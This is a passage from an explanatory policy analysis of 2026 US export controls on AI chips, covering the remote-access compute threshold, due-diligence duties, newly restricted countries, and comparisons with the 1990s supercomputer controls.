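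The rule applies to data centres in any country if the customer has a headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means access to more than 12 million units of TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H100s.

Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 800 H100s to a company in Singapore whose parent is in Shanghai. The chips' total TPP is about 12.7 million, so anyone who knowingly supplies them for this purpose needs a licence. If the operator instead keeps 400 chips in Norway and 400 in Canada, the rule counts the sites together only if they are "linked data centres", meaning the operator networks them to share resources and balance work as a single unit. Otherwise, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP and falls below the threshold.

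Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they supply to these customers. This would inconvenience a customer training one large model, because its chips have to exchange results, but a customer using a finished model to answer users' questions could divide the work easily.

The rule still applies after delivery. If the Norwegian operator bought its chips for local hospitals and later rented 800 of them to the Singapore company, the operator would need a licence, even if it had not taken part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold had 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Officials review applications case by case.

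Operators do not need a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shops and social media companies show their users. The bureau considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption depends only on use, since a company can train a recommender system and a military model on the same chips. An operator may not be able to tell what a customer's chips are calculating, even though it can see how many the customer is using. Engineers who checked usage logs during the Cold War found the same problem.

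The bureau also formally removed the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, along with a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The 2026 rule restricts the computing power that a Chinese company can rent abroad, but the control on weights no longer applies when the company transfers the trained model to China.

### Five more countries, and what sellers must check

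Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

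Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List the same month, is based in Singapore. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A performance limit cannot prevent such diversion if exports to the first buyer's country need no licence.

The bureau requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice a seller has to find out:

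1. Whether the chip is above the performance limits.
2. Whether its destination needs a licence, and whether the American exemption applies.
3. Where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the buyer.
4. Which customers the data centre will serve, including any who will use the chips through an intermediary.
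5. How much computing power those customers will get, counting linked sites together.
6. Whether they will use it only for recommender systems.

A seller can answer the first question from its own data sheet, but most of the others depend on information that the buyer or the data centre holds. Silicon Graphics faced a similar problem in its sale to Chelyabinsk-70. A cloud operator is in a better position than a computer manufacturer was, because it bills its customers and can cut them off. But it may see only a reseller's name on the account.

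| Control | What the product can do | Who receives or controls it | What it will be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, 2022 | Speed and interconnection | Anyone in China | Any use |
| Supercomputer control, 2022 | Total speed of the finished machine within a volume | Anyone in China | Building or running the machine |
| Chip limits, 2023 | TPP and performance density | Companies in restricted countries; stricter for those with D:5 or Macau parents | Any use |
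| Remote access, 2026 | Advanced chips; over 12 million TPP in total | Customers with D:5 or Macau parents | Data centre services, except recommender systems |
| Five countries, 2026 | Advanced chips | Any company without an American parent | Any use |

The parent-company test covers far more buyers than the Entity List because officials do not have to name a company for the restriction to apply. It also covers companies with no known military connection, so a Shanghai start-up that designs medicines needs the same permission to rent 800 H100s as a weapons contractor does.

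### How the 1990s experience applies

The old computer limits failed mainly because customers could link many permitted machines. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made a similar case against the chip limits in *Whack-a-Chip*. They argued that the Chinese company Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20 chips, which it could buy legally, and that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

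Arithmetic partly supports this view. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. Each H20 draws about 400 watts and an H100 about 700, so the permitted chips would use nearly four times as much electricity for the same theoretical performance, before any loss from splitting the work across more chips. A rich company might accept the higher electricity bill. Tencent's model shows that Chinese companies could train a capable model on permitted chips, but not how much faster or cheaper training would have been with H100s.

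DeepSeek's V3, released a month after *Whack-a-Chip*, was more striking evidence. The company reported that training the model took 2.79 million chip-hours on its H800s, or about 57 days. To work around the chips' slower interconnection, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. It would probably have needed some of these units for communication on H100s too, so the slower interconnection took up at most about 15 percent of each chip's processing units. The 2022 interconnection limit therefore seems to have made little difference to this model.

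The same figures raise doubts about the threshold for remote access. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s in one data centre and remain just below 12 million TPP. If it used them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its chips, it could repeat V3's training in about five months. But V3 is an old model by the standards of 2026, and the threshold would be a much greater obstacle to a company that wanted to train the most advanced models.

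In 1999 officials asked companies which computers they planned to sell and set the limit just above them. Since 2022 Nvidia has instead designed chips to fall just below the limits. Fixed limits therefore probably control the speed of each chip better than the earlier limits did, but they leave a gap wherever officials have chosen the wrong measure. Nvidia used one such gap when it slowed the A800's interconnect without slowing its arithmetic, and another when it gave the H20 fast memory.

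The limits become outdated quickly, as they did in the 1990s. In 1999, some desktop processors overtook the military limit for Tier 3. Similarly, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale in October 2022, was already above the main limit by the 2023 measure, with a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia soon made a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

An old limit can still hold a rival back if the best chips keep getting faster. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, more than seven times the A100's. If Chinese companies can buy only chips below 4,800, their disadvantage grows with each generation. In the 1990s US officials avoided this effect by raising the limits as computers on the market got faster. The government did something similar in January 2026, when it opened chips of up to 21,000 TPP to case-by-case review.

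AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s, partly because few companies can make them. Anyone could then assemble a cluster from personal computers sold by many manufacturers, whereas Nvidia and a handful of other firms design the leading AI chips, and most rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them. But China has its own designers and factories. The Shenzhen centre's LineShine supercomputer shows that they can supply tens of thousands of fast processors, although that machine is relatively weak at AI arithmetic.

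The other difference is quantity. A weapons programme of the 1990s might have needed only a few computers, so even a small leak could defeat the controls. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s. These chips alone draw around 11 megawatts, and it is hard to acquire, power and cool so many in secret. Individual AI chips are uncontrollable by the Stanford researchers' warning signs, because Nvidia sells far too many to track. But a government may still be able to monitor large data centres.

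The Megaspeed case weakens this argument. At a hypothetical $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, one tenth of the reported $12 billion would buy 30,000 chips, nearly twice as many as Meta used. If one intermediary could divert that many, the need for large quantities would offer little protection. Public information does not establish how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, reached China.

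The number of chips matters much less once a model exists. A company can run a finished model on a few chips, or adapt it for a new purpose with far fewer than its developer needed to train it. Warhead simulation needs much less computing power than training a leading AI model, and a single modern chip provides far more than the Stanford researchers estimated it would require.

Chinese companies' statements and behaviour suggest that the controls have had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had a reason to emphasise the obstacles his engineers had overcome, but DeepSeek's later success with 2,048 chips did not disprove the shortage he described. Chinese demand for chips in foreign data centres also suggests a shortage, since a company that could buy enough chips at home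 would have less reason to rent them abroad. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese companies also rent computers abroad to be near their foreign customers.
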